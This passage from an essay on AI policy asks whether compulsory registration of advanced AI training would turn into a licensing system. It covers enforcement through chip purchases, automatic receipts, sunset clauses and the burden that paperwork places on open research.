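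Some registers have not led to licensing for everyone on them. Every maker of medical devices in the United States must register and list its products, but the strictest approval rules apply only to the riskier ones. Europe's register of data processing never became a general licensing system either. The American Enterprise Institute supports compulsory transparency for AI as an alternative to detailed rules, which it thinks would go out of date too quickly.

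The objection applies most strongly to enforcement. If only companies that file can buy advanced chips, an official who can reject a declaration can stop a company from training, which makes the registry a licensing system in effect. Legislators could prevent this by making acceptance automatic. Once a company had answered every question, the system would issue a receipt that allowed it to buy chips and train. Officials could question the answers later, but they couldn't withhold the receipt because they disliked the project. The law could also expire unless legislators renewed it, as ARI's whole scheme would after nine years.

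Even without licensing, paperwork can favour large companies. Guha and colleagues warn that heavy registration duties could concentrate AI development in big organisations and discourage open research, the source of much of what the public and regulators know about these models. A short form and a high threshold would spare most researchers this burden. If legislators lowered the threshold to catch smaller dangerous models, they would have to decide how much open research they were willing to lose.
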